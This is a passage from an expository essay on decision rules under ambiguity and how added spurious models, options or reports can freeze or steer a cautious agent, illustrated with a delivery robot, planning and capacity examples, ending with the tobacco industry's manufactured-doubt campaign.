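Watson and Holmes give an example in which doubt shifts the choice away from the status quo. The decision, a fictitious one from Gianluca Baio and Philip Dawid, is whether a health service should fund vaccination against an infectious disease. Under the status quo, patients visit their doctor and take over-the-counter drugs. A model with 28 parameters estimates the costs and the effects on health, including the chance of complications, hospital stays and deaths. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its losses vary more.

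Watson and Holmes then widened the set to include every distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the original, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The worst distribution in such a set multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\lambda L}$, where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ grows with the size of the set, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Bad outcomes gain probability at the expense of good ones. Watson and Holmes show that the worst-case loss at first rises with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. For a small KL radius $C$ this gives approximately

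$$\text{worst-case loss} \approx \text{mean} + \text{standard deviation} \times \sqrt{2C}$$

Suppose the status quo has a mean loss of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and vaccination has a mean loss of 102 and a standard deviation of 10. The two worst cases are equal when $\sqrt{2C}$ is 0.1, or $C$ is 0.005. A coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time is about that far from a fair one. In Watson and Holmes's calculation, the status quo also stopped being the best choice at a very small radius.

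As a check, they reweighted the model's simulated outcomes at random, without favouring the bad ones, and compared the two options. Vaccination never became more likely to be the better option, even with weights far from the original ones. So the switch to vaccination came from looking at the worst case, and an agent that averaged over possible errors would have kept the status quo. A unanimity agent would also have kept it, because vaccination is worse under the original model, which remains in the set when the set is widened.

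A campaigner who tried to block this vaccine by spreading general doubt about the disease could therefore persuade a maxmin health service to fund it. To block it, the campaigner would have to raise doubt about vaccination in particular, for example about its side effects, without making the status quo look worse. A KL set widens the doubt about both options, whereas someone who supplies a spurious model can choose which option it makes look worse.

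Job search is a second case. In *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2001) found that more risk in the wage distribution raises the lowest wage an unemployed worker will accept, while less confidence about which distribution is right lowers it. A less confident worker therefore takes an offer sooner.

A simplified version shows why. A worker has one more offer to come, and unemployment benefit is worth 40 to her. If the offer is equally likely to be 40 or 80, waiting is worth 60. If it is equally likely to be 20 or 100, she would turn down the 20 and live on the benefit, so waiting is worth 70. Now suppose the offer will be 40 or 80, but the chance of 80 could be anything from 25 to 75 percent. A maxmin worker values waiting at 50 and accepts a job paying 55, which she would have refused in the other two cases.

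*An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2011) tested the prediction in a laboratory, where participants searched for points instead of wages. On average, they searched for less time when they did not know how the points were distributed, and they lowered the score they would settle for. They responded to ambiguity by committing sooner, whereas a theory that linked ambiguity to delay would have predicted a longer search.

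### What has to be true for doubt to freeze an agent

These cases suggest that ambiguity aversion does not by itself produce inaction. The maxmin shopkeeper bought insurance, the maxmin worker took the job, and the maxmin robot stopped on the footpath because each was avoiding the option whose worst case had become worse. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than simply avoid ambiguity, and that the robust choice depends on the context. On that view too, ambiguity gives an agent no general reason to do nothing.

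Doubt can freeze a maxmin agent only if the fallback still looks safe, or at least safer than the alternatives, under every model the agent takes seriously. An agent that follows the unanimity rule will take even a fallback that looks dangerous, provided it is the status quo and each alternative looks worse under at least one model. For a minimax-regret agent to freeze, the possible losses from acting must also outweigh the possible gains.

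Suppose the delivery robot has stopped on a tram crossing because of the roadworks sign, and then learns that an unscheduled tram may be coming. In the worst case, driving on is still worth −20, but staying put is now worth −50. A maxmin robot therefore drives on. A unanimity robot whose status quo is staying put remains on the rails, because driving on is still worse than staying put under the sign model.

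## How added models can choose the agent's action

An unscheduled tram made the maxmin robot's fallback look dangerous, so the robot started moving again. An adversary can produce the same effect with a false report of a tram. By choosing which actions to discredit, the adversary can often decide which action the agent takes.

### Lowering every rival

Let $V(a)$ be the worst case of action $a$ over a maxmin agent's current set, and suppose an adversary adds a set $N$ of spurious models. The new worst case is

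$$V'(a) = \min\Bigl(V(a),\ \min_{n \in N} E_n(a)\Bigr) \le V(a)$$

The adversary therefore can't promote its target $t$ and has to demote everything else. The agent takes the target if

$$V'(b) < V'(t) \quad \text{for every other action } b$$

The adversary does best by adding models that leave the target action's worst case unchanged and make the worst case of each stronger rival lower than the target's. The freezing condition is the special case in which the target is the fallback action.

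Suppose a robot can proceed, detour or stop, and under its map model these actions are worth 10, 6 and 2. An adversary then adds three spurious models, one at a time. In the trench model, the street ahead has a hole in it, and the actions are worth −20, 5 and 2. In the side-street model, the detour is impassable, and the actions are worth 10, −10 and 2. In the tram model, a tram is heading for the place where the robot would stop, and the actions are worth 5, 5 and −30. The table shows the worst case for each action after each model is added.

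| Models in the set | Proceed | Detour | Stop | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 10 | 6 | 2 | Proceed |
| Map, trench | −20 | 5 | 2 | Detour |
| Map, trench, side street | −20 | −10 | 2 | Stop |
| Map, trench, side street, tram | −20 | −10 | −30 | Detour |

The robot stops even though stopping is not the best action under any model in its set. Proceeding is best under the map and side-street models, and the detour is best under the trench model. The adversary got the robot to stop without giving it a reason to think stopping was a good idea.

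A minimax-regret robot would make the same four choices. A unanimity robot whose status quo is stopping would make the first three, but adding the tram model wouldn't get it moving again. A maxmin robot that can randomize differs only at the last step. Its best policy there is to detour about 53 percent of the time, proceed 26 percent and stop 21 percent, so the adversary can't be sure of finding it in the side street.

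### What a safe fallback guarantees

If a fallback is worth $c$ under every model the agent might admit, the agent can never choose an action whose worst case is already below $c$, because adding models cannot raise that worst case. In the example, the trench model ruled out proceeding as long as stopping was worth 2, and the side-street model then ruled out the detour. The detour became an option again only because the tram model made stopping unsafe.

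Other actions can also have floors. If the robot refused every model that valued the detour below 3, nobody could make it stop by adding models, because the detour would always have a better worst case than stopping.

The floor also limits how much the agent can lose from steering. If the true model is in the set, the true value of the chosen action is at least its worst-case value in the set, which is at least $c$. So if the map is right and stopping is worth 2 under every model, the robot can lose at most 8 points, the difference between proceeding and stopping.

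This guarantee fails if the set doesn't contain the true model. None of the robot's models includes a thief in the side street, so the detour's worst case of 5 doesn't account for a robbery. The adversary can steer the robot towards a danger it has never considered by making it guard against other dangers.

Even without an adversary, such omissions may be common. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims (2001) criticized economists who had begun using minimax methods to choose monetary policies that would hold up if their models were wrong. These economists allowed for errors in the coefficients of linear approximations to the economy, but they left out the lower limit of zero on interest rates and the role of government budgets in determining prices. Their models therefore could not represent a deflationary spiral that a central bank cannot stop. Sims thought that danger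 was much more important than the exact coefficients. He also thought it was more important to know whether inflation affects output in the long run, which the economists had settled by assumption.

Sims attributed this to researchers' tendency to apply minimax to deviations that are technically convenient and uncontroversial. The recommended policy then stays close to the central model's, and the "rhetoric of robustness" may discourage anyone from examining the awkward possibilities. He was writing about well-meaning economists, but an adversary who knows which possibilities the designers left out can exploit the same habit.

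He still thought minimax calculations were useful for examining one's uncertainty. A decision-maker can work out which beliefs would justify the recommended action, and discard the recommendation if those beliefs make no sense. In the robot's case, stopping after the first two spurious models is the best choice for an averaging agent only if the agent gives those models a combined weight of at least 50 percent. A designer who would never give two anonymous reports that much weight has a reason to distrust the decision. This check can catch a spurious model that has too much influence, but it can't supply a missing model.

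### How few scenarios can decide a plan

Infrastructure planners often list several future scenarios and choose a plan by a minimax rule, so they don't have to agree on probabilities. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) argue that this often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

They prove that if a decision consists of $n$ continuous quantities, at most $n+1$ of the scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner lists. The result holds for costs and for regrets. It assumes that the possible decisions form a convex set (any mixture of two allowed decisions is also allowed) and that each group of scenarios gives a single best answer. Within each scenario, the decisions costing no more than a given amount must also form a convex set.

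When there is only one quantity to choose, two scenarios are enough to determine the minimax-regret choice. Suppose a planner is deciding how much generating capacity to buy, and each surplus gigawatt causes 1 unit of regret while each missing gigawatt causes 3. If the lowest scenario requires 44 gigawatts and the highest requires 50, the minimax-regret choice is 48.5 gigawatts, which gives 4.5 units of regret in both. Adding scenarios between 44 and 50 would not change that choice, but adding one that requires 52 gigawatts would raise it to 50.

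Anderson and Zachary found the same pattern in Britain, where the electricity system operator advises the government each year on how much capacity to secure for a coming winter. For its 2015 report, the operator considered five main scenarios and 14 minor ones. It valued unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt, then applied minimax regret, which planners call "least worst regret". This gave 47.8 gigawatts for the winter of 2019–20. Two of the minor scenarios alone determined that figure, and the other 17 scenarios could have changed without affecting it, provided none became more extreme than those two.

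The operator still uses the method and has a stake in the result. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) notes that a blackout would damage the operator's reputation, while surplus capacity costs it nothing. The panel presumes a natural tendency to buy slightly too much, but has no evidence that the operator has substantially exploited its position.

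The operator has moved some of the uncertainty out of the scenarios and into statistical simulations. Because the regret calculation now includes fewer scenarios, the operator has added a premium by hand to keep reliability at its earlier level. For 2027/28, the premium was 0.4 of the 5.0 gigawatts it recommended buying. One would expect it to need such a premium if the list of scenarios had been determining how cautious the plan was.

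The limit of $n+1$ does not apply to yes-or-no decisions. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which minimax regret rejects all three projects. Leaving out any one scenario changes this result, and each omission gives a different selection of projects. Someone who could remove any one scenario could therefore choose among five plans. If the planner had started with only four of the scenarios, someone could cancel every project by adding the fifth.

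In the journal version of the paper, Anderson and Zachary (2023) propose a more structured set of scenarios as a partial remedy. For example, the planner can group extreme scenarios around a core one and require that none be more likely than its core. In the robot example, this would cap each spurious model's weight at one half. After the trench model, proceeding would have a worst case of −5 instead of −20, and after the side-street model, the detour would have a worst case of −2 instead of −10. The robot would still detour and then stop, so an adversary can overcome this protection with bad enough scenarios.

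### Options that nobody chooses

Planners have a good reason to compare regrets rather than costs. Suppose a robot has no safe fallback, and someone gets it to add a model in which a gas explosion loses it 999 points if it proceeds and 1,000 if it does anything else. A maxmin robot would proceed to save one point, whatever its other models implied. Under minimax regret, the added model would hardly matter, because in it no action is more than one point worse than the best. Anderson and Zachary compared minimax regret with minimax cost on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under minimax cost.

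Regret depends on which options are available, so an adversary can also change the choice by adding an option instead of a model. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can build any combination of three projects, and the cost of a combination is the sum of its projects' costs. Negative costs are savings.

| Scenario | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
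| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

If X and Y are the only options, minimax regret selects both, each with a largest regret of 1. Adding Z makes minimax regret drop X and select only Y, with a largest regret of 2, even though the planner doesn't build Z.

The change comes from scenario C, where the best plan without Z is to build only Y, which saves 2. X and Y together save 1, so their regret is 1. With Z available, Y and Z together would save 4, and the regret of building X and Y rises to 3. The regret of building Y alone also rises in scenario C, from 0 to 2, but it was already 2 in scenario A. A company that wanted to keep X from being built could therefore propose Z without expecting to win the contract.

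Minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on a third. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the single cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable costs. The added option must be so cheap in that scenario that every other option has high regret there, and so expensive in the other scenarios that the planner won't choose it.

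The same method works on the robot. With the map and trench models in its set, a minimax-regret robot takes the detour. Suppose someone suggests a shortcut through a builder's yard, worth 40 under the map model and −30 under the trench model. The largest regrets become 30 for proceeding, 34 for the detour, 38 for stopping and 35 for the shortcut, so the robot proceeds. Stopping still guarantees a value of 2 under both models, but that doesn't protect an agent that compares regrets. A maxmin robot would ignore the shortcut and take the detour as before.

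Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) conclude in *CSNP*, a note for Britain's system operator, that least worst regret is "open to gaming by interested parties". They call its objectivity illusory and recommend assigning probabilities, then testing how much the decision depends on them. But the case against the method is mathematical, and neither they nor Anderson and Zachary give an example of a firm that has gamed a planner this way.

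A designer can't easily repair the rule. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any continuous, non-decreasing rule based on regrets violates the independence principle unless it amounts to averaging costs with some set of probabilities. They suggest measuring each option against the median option instead of the best one, since a single extreme proposal has less effect on the median. That may make the rule harder to game, but they don't claim it removes the problem.

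### How an agent reads contradictory reports

An agent may not keep every model that a report suggests. It may instead settle contradictions by a rule, such as treating a contested report as false. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) analyses how such rules affect what an adversary can achieve. The graph model represents a conflict as a set of states and the moves that each party can make between them. Kato adds actions such as announcements, military exercises and leaks, which change only what the parties believe about each other's moves.

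A party may have evidence that a given move is possible, evidence that it is not, both, or neither, but it must still act as if the move were either possible or impossible. In one of Kato's examples, a party considers a move that a rival may be able to punish, and a third party hopes the move goes ahead. The rival can hold an exercise to suggest that its threat is real, and the third party can leak evidence that the threat is empty.

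If the party had evidence only against the threat but treats contested threats as real, the exercise is enough to deter it. If it had evidence only for the threat but treats contested threats as empty, the leak is enough to make the move attractive again. The party ends up with the same contradictory evidence in both cases, and the outcome depends on how it treats contested threats.

There are four consistent ways to settle the cases of no evidence and contradictory evidence. The table applies them to a robot receiving reports about a trench. Under all four, the robot stops if all its reports indicate a trench and goes on if they all indicate a clear path.

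| What the robot acts on | No reports | Conflicting reports | What added reports can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report of a trench | Goes on | Stops | Only stop it |
| Any report of a clear path | Stops | Goes on | Only set it going |
| Only an uncontested report of a trench | Goes on | Goes on | Either |
| Only an uncontested report of a clear path | Stops | Stops | Either |

A maxmin robot that adds a model for every report of a trench behaves like the one in the first row. Anyone can stop it by reporting a trench, though no one can persuade it to ignore a real one. To prevent this freezing, a designer might program the robot to disregard contested hazards, but then one false report of a clear path could send it into a trench that another report had correctly described.

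The immunity in the first row covers only reports about hazards. Kato finds that evidence about a party's own options has the opposite effect. If a party believes any evidence that one of its own moves is possible, more such evidence can make it bolder but not more cautious. A false report that a new path has opened could therefore tempt a robot to take it, even if denying that the trench exists could not make the robot bolder.

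Uncertainty about which side a third party will support can also influence two opponents at once. Kato illustrates this with the 1995 negotiations that merged two rival disc formats into the DVD. A group of computer companies could punish either camp for launching alone by refusing to support its format or by endorsing the other. In one account from the period, Sony and Philips heard that IBM was about to adopt the rival format, while Toshiba's designers heard that Sony's techniques were preferable.

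In Kato's model, a group that might favour either camp deters both from launching alone if they treat contradictory evidence about its intentions as a credible threat, and deters neither if they treat that evidence as no threat. Kato reconstructed the camps' preferences and does not claim that the model explains why they agreed. The analysis shows what follows from each way of reading the evidence, but does not measure how often people or machines read it either way.

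It also assumes that evidence only accumulates, so a contradiction is permanent. No further report can turn "both" back into "yes" or "no". An adversary therefore needs to contradict a claim only once and gains nothing by contradicting it again. Kato notes that this would change if parties could retract evidence or discredit its source. The robot could also resolve a contradiction if it had grounds for throwing out a report it had already admitted.

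## Which models a cautious agent should take seriously

An agent needs an admission test to reject a report or the model it suggests. Most of the attacks so far relied on a lenient test. The robot stopped at the roadworks sign because its software gave the sign model full influence as soon as it entered the set, regardless of how reliable such signs had been.

Decision theorists have proposed several ways to limit the influence of doubtful models. We can compare them using the example of the robot on the stretch of footpath with no side street. As before, if the robot goes on, it gains 12 points if the path is clear and loses 28 if there is a trench. The expected value of going on is therefore $12 - 40p$, where $p$ is the probability of a trench. This is 10 under the map model, where $p$ is 5 percent, and −20 under the spurious sign model, where $p$ is 80 percent. Stopping is worth 0.

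### A cut-off for poor fit

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, have the agent compare how well its models explain the evidence and drop those that do much worse than the best. Model $m$ stays in the set if

$$P_m(\text{data}) \ \ge\ \alpha \max_{n \in M} P_n(\text{data})$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A higher $\alpha$ makes the test stricter. In simple cases, a value of about 0.15 matches the usual statistical test at the 5 percent level.

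Suppose the robot sets $\alpha$ at 0.1 and starts recording whether paths with such signs are clear. The probability that a path is clear is 95 percent under the map model and 20 percent under the sign model. After one clear path, the sign model is 0.21 times as likely as the map model. That ratio is above $\alpha$, so the robot keeps the sign model, and a maxmin robot stops. After two clear paths, the ratio is 0.04, so the robot drops the sign model and goes on.

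An agent using this test can also restore a model it has dropped, because it repeats the test on the whole record each time. If an adversary fakes a trench on the third path, the ratio rises to 0.71 and the sign model returns with full influence. The robot then needs two more clear paths to drop it again.

More evidence can widen the set even if none of it is fake. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, an agent draws balls from a series of urns. One ball has the same colour in every urn, and someone replaces the other four each time. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the agent's probability range for the colour of the fixed ball is wider after 20 draws than after 5, although the share of black draws is the same. A longer record gives the agent more ways to explain the draws by changes in the other four balls. The range eventually narrows, but the agent never learns what the next urn will contain.

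### A penalty for distance

An agent can also consider every possible model but discount the implausible ones. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini axiomatized the general form of this rule, known as *variational preferences*, in 2006:

$$V(a) = \min_{p}\ \bigl\{ E_p(a) + c(p) \bigr\}$$

The term $c(p)$ is a penalty in points. Adding it to an action's value under $p$ makes that model less likely to be the one that determines the worst case. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues make the penalty grow with the distance from a set $Q$ of trusted models, which have a scientific or other substantive motivation. In the most tractable version,

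$$c(p) = \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $R$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a lower $\lambda$ means a greater fear that the trusted models are wrong. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the rule becomes maxmin over the trusted models alone.

If the map model is the only trusted one and $\lambda$ is 20, the sign model carries a penalty of 38 points, which raises its score for going on from −20 to 18. The lowest total, about 6.5, comes from a model in which the chance of a trench is about 28 percent, so the robot goes on. The sign makes no difference because the robot had already considered a trench probability of 80 percent and discounted it.

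The adversary can stop this robot by getting the sign model into the trusted set, where it carries no penalty. Going on is then worth about −24, even worse than under maxmin, because the robot also guards against errors in the sign model. The adversary can also stop the robot by convincing it that falling into a trench would lose it 46 points instead of 28, although going on would still be worth 9.1 under the map model. A designer could prevent this by setting $\lambda$ higher, but the robot would then have less protection against real errors in the map.

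### Weights over models

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed *smooth ambiguity preferences* in 2005. The agent gives each model a weight $\mu(m)$, with the weights summing to one, and evaluates an action by

$$V(a) = \sum_{m \in M} \mu(m)\, \phi\bigl(E_m(a)\bigr)$$

If $\phi$ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If $\phi$ is concave, models that predict a bad outcome for the action count for more than their weight. With $\phi(x) = -e^{-x/10}$, for example, continuing scores −0.37 under the map model and −7.39 under the sign model, and stopping scores −1. The robot stops when the sign model's weight exceeds 9 percent, compared with 33 percent under ordinary averaging. With $\phi(x) = -e^{-x/5}$, the threshold falls to 1.6 percent.

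A model with little weight therefore has little influence, but the robot needs some way of setting the weights. If it starts the sign model at 1 percent and updates by Bayes' rule, one faked trench raises that model's weight to 14 percent, which is enough to stop the robot. If it gives every hypothesis on its list the same weight, an adversary can add hypotheses to the list instead of faking evidence. Ten slightly different stories about a trench, listed with one other hypothesis, would receive ten elevenths of the total weight.

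### Caution that depends on the stakes

Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, lets the set of models grow with what the agent could lose. The agent ranks its sets in order of confidence, with each inside the next. A function $D$, the *cautiousness coefficient*, picks a set according to the stakes $\sigma(a)$ of each action, and the agent applies the maxmin rule to that set:

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in D(\sigma(a))} E_p(a)$$

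In Hill's example, an urn holds a million balls. A governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are red. He can bet that a ball drawn from the urn is blue, winning $10,000 if he is right and losing $1 million if he is wrong. If he trusts the advisers, the bet is worth at least $9,989.90. When both amounts are a thousand times larger, he could lose a billion dollars, so he relies only on what he knows for certain. He then allows for 10,000 red balls and values the bet at −$100,000. An ordinary maxmin agent cannot accept the small bet and refuse the large one, because it uses the same set of models for both.

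This approach appeals to designers because a doubtful model only matters when a lot is at stake. Suppose the robot uses only the map model when it can lose at most 100 points, and adds the sign model when it can lose more. On an ordinary path its worst outcome is −28, so it ignores the sign.

But Hill measures the stakes by the worst consequence an action could have with any nonzero probability. An adversary could claim that a gas main runs under the path and that there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 points. If the robot believes this, the expected value of going on falls by only about 0.001 points, but the stakes rise above 100, so the robot now includes the sign model and stops. Hill chose this measure to make the theory concrete and doesn't claim it is the best one. Ignoring very small probabilities would block this attack, but would also mean ignoring some rare disasters.

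### Models built to fit the evidence

The cut-off and the weights both favour models that make the evidence probable. That is a sensible standard if someone proposed the model before seeing the evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) analyses a persuader who can propose a model afterwards. The persuader cannot change the evidence, but offers a new account of how it arose. The audience finds a model more compelling the better it explains the evidence, given the audience's prior beliefs about the world.

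Aina, in *Tailored Stories*, defines this *fit* as the probability that a model gives to the observed signal, using the receiver's prior. If $T$ is the event of a trench, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_m(T \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(T)\,P_m(\text{data} \mid T)}{\text{fit}} \quad \text{so} \quad \text{fit} \le \frac{P(T)}{P_m(T \mid \text{data})}$$

because no probability can exceed one. A model that raises the chance of a trench from 5 to 50 percent can therefore have a fit of at most 0.1. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this trade-off in general terms, finding that models which fit better move beliefs less.

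The trade-off limits a persuader less than it seems to, because the true model may fit the data badly. Suppose the robot's camera recorded ten flickers of pure noise, each light or dark. The true model gives any particular sequence a probability of about one in a thousand. An adversary who has seen the sequence claims that a trench always produces this pattern and that a clear path produces it about 5 percent of the time. The table compares the true model and the adversary's model with a third, under which the pattern was inevitable.

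| Model | Pattern if trench | Pattern if clear | Fit | Chance of a trench afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model (noise) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5% |
| Adversary's model | 1 | 0.053 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Inevitable pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

The adversary's model fits the data about a hundred times better than the true model. If the robot compares only these two, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, it drops the true model and keeps the false one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam reach the same conclusion about people, who can be most misled when the true model fits poorly, even if someone has shown it to them.

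A rival persuader could propose that the pattern was inevitable. Any $\alpha$ above one sixth would then exclude every model that raised the chance of a trench to 30 percent or more, the level at which the robot stops. But this protects the robot by making the flickers meaningless, and it would have made them meaningless even if they had contained a real warning. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competition between persuaders also tends to neutralize the data.

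Their audience adopts a single model, whereas a cautious agent keeps several. This makes the adversary's task easier, since a spurious model only has to come close enough to the best one to stay in the set. More data does not necessarily help. In *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023), a well-meaning sender supplies data that a biased narrator interprets, and disclosing all of it can backfire.

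One defence is to judge models only on evidence that arrived after they were proposed. The adversary's model of the flickers would probably fail on the next ten. But a persuader can also submit several models in advance, as Aina allows, and let the agent adopt whichever fits. Ten flickers have only 1,024 possible patterns, so an adversary who submitted one model for each would be certain to have one that fitted perfectly. The agent would also have to limit how many models each source may submit, or trust a source less each time one of its models fails.

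### Too lenient or too strict

Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1991), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, object to tests that are too lenient. They argue that when an autonomous agent plays safe with a lot of conflicting, unreliable data, poor evidence needlessly weakens its conclusions. Their example is a hungry agent with some berries that are red, soft, local and picked on a rainy day. In past samples, 70 to 90 percent of red berries were good to eat, as were 35 to 45 percent of soft ones, 70 to 75 percent of local ones and 30 to 50 percent of those picked in the rain. The agent has no figures for berries with all four properties.

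A method that Kyburg published separately the same year covers all the conflicting ranges and gives 30 to 90 percent. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg instead drop any range that contains a narrower one, so that a vague report can't weaken a more precise report that agrees with it. The range for local berries then replaces the range for red ones, and the range for soft berries replaces the range for those picked in the rain, which gives 35 to 75 percent. An agent that eats only if the chance is at least one third would eat under the second method but not the first.

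This remedy works against vague doubt, but it makes falsely precise reports more effective. If someone planted a report that 5 to 6 percent of such berries were good, the answer would become 5 to 75 percent, and the agent would refuse to eat. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg considered unreliable data but not forged data. They accept that extreme conflict between strong pieces of evidence should lead to a weak conclusion, and a forger can create such a conflict.

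A designer could respond with a stricter test, but it may also exclude models that are true and unwelcome. If a road crew's genuine sign and a thief's fake look identical, and the robot has the same record of past signs in both cases, any test based on fit will treat them alike. A robot that drops the sign model after two clear paths will drive past the genuine sign into the trench, which is the kind of accident that keeping several models was meant to prevent.

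How strict the robot should be depends partly on what share of signs are fake. If the chance of a trench is 80 percent behind a genuine sign and 5 percent behind a fake one, stopping is worthwhile on average only if more than a third of signs are genuine. An adversary can lower that share by putting up more fakes, which either keeps stopping the robot or leads its designers to make it ignore road crews' genuine signs.

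### When revising the set improves decisions

Cheng (2026), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, asks when a maxmin agent does better by using data to revise its set of models than by ignoring the data. Cheng compares the two by their expected payoff under the true model. The outcomes are independent, but their probabilities may differ from one to the next, so the agent may never be able to identify the true model.

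The true model must be in the initial set, and the revised set, including mixtures of its members, must still contain the true model's forecast of future outcomes. Cheng proves that if it doesn't, the agent will do worse in some choice between an uncertain action and one with a fixed value than if it had never looked at the data. The robot's choice between going on and stopping has this form.

Tests based on likelihood can fail this condition even without an adversary. In Cheng's example, Netflix thinks that either every user likes a film with probability 1/3, or each user likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, and the probability may differ between users. Promoting the film aggressively earns 2 if a user likes it and −1 if not, while promoting it mildly earns 1/2 if a user likes it and 0 if not. The worst case is a probability of 1/3, so without data Netflix chooses mild promotion, which has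 an expected payoff of 1/6 in that case.

Suppose this worst case is true and a third of a large sample liked the film. The varying model can fit the sample better than the truth by assigning a probability of liking the film of 1 to each user who liked it and 3/5 to each user who didn't. If Netflix keeps only the models with the highest likelihood, it discards the truth, promotes the film aggressively and earns 0 on average. A cut-off only delays this mistake. These figures imply that an $\alpha$ of 0.1 rejects the true model after about 90 users. Weighting the models doesn't reliably avoid the problem either, because Bayesian updating can also concentrate on false models in such cases, according to Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*.

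In Cheng's alternative, the agent keeps every model whose average forecast over the sample is close to the observed frequency. Matching the exact sequence of outcomes gives a model no further advantage, and with enough data the true model almost surely stays in the set.

In one application, each outcome depends partly on a stable factor that the agent can learn about and partly on local conditions that it can't. If local conditions have a share $\delta$ of the influence, then with plenty of data the agent's range for the next outcome is the observed frequency plus or minus $\delta$. Suppose the robot has found trenches on 5 of 100 paths and $\delta$ is 10 percent. Leaving sampling error aside, its range is 0 to 15 percent, so the robot goes on. An adversary would have to add 19 false reports of trenches to push the top of the range past 30 percent, whereas one faked trench was enough against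 the weighted models.

This protection comes from the designer's choice of $\delta$, which limits how different the next path can be. Without that limit, no test on past data can rule out a model that matches the record perfectly but in which someone dug a trench this morning.

Even if the true model survives, revising the set can leave the agent worse off. Cheng proves that this never happens in *monotone* problems, where the payoffs of all the actions rise and fall together, but it can happen in others. Suppose Netflix may instead include the film, earning 1 if a user likes it and −1 otherwise, or remove it, earning 0 if the user likes it and 1 otherwise. Without data, it removes the film. If every user in fact likes the film with probability 3/5, Cheng's method correctly discards the 1/3 model, and Netflix then includes the film. That earns 1/5 on average, whereas removing it would have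 earned 2/5.

An adversary can break several of these conditions. If it forges records, the observed frequencies no longer reflect the true model, so even Cheng's method may discard that model. If the agent revises its set of models by likelihood, a story tailored to the evidence can make it drop the true one. Adding a side street that is worth more when the main path is blocked makes the robot's problem non-monotone, so steering becomes possible.

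However, the adversary can freeze the robot without breaking any of them. Planting a model leaves the true one in the set, and if the planted model also remains after the revision, the robot stops both before and after looking at the data. Cheng's guarantee still holds, because it is only that the robot will do no worse with the data than without it.

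## Manufactured doubt in tobacco and climate policy

American tobacco companies spent decades spreading doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, and lawsuits later made many of their internal documents public. Few other attempts to stop a decision by adding doubt are as well documented. The documents are clear evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence that the doubt delayed regulation or that regulators were vulnerable because they were cautious.

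### The tobacco campaign

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and the next year a laboratory study found that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. The heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953. According to Trinity College's *Fake News*, which cites the historian Allan Brandt, they met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton the next day.

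Three weeks later, the companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It claimed that lung cancer had many possible causes, that authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was no proof smoking was one. The companies said they believed their products were harmless, but their only argument for this was that critics had dropped earlier charges against tobacco for lack of evidence. They promised to pay for more research through the new committee.

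*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) summarizes the committee's next steps, drawing on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*. The committee hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, and in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable studies and questioned the others. It also supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose research showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings were true, but evidence of another cause helped the companies obscure cigarettes' role.

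Tobacco companies could borrow from an earlier campaign by the sugar industry, which had set up a research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

The tobacco industry used publicity as well as research to create doubt. In the 1960s, its Tobacco Institute published a journal for physicians and scientists that gave priority to stories casting doubt on the link between smoking and disease. *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) quotes advice to the institute that headlines should emphasize "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!" PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes a 1963 document by the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson as evidence that top executives already knew smoking was dangerous.

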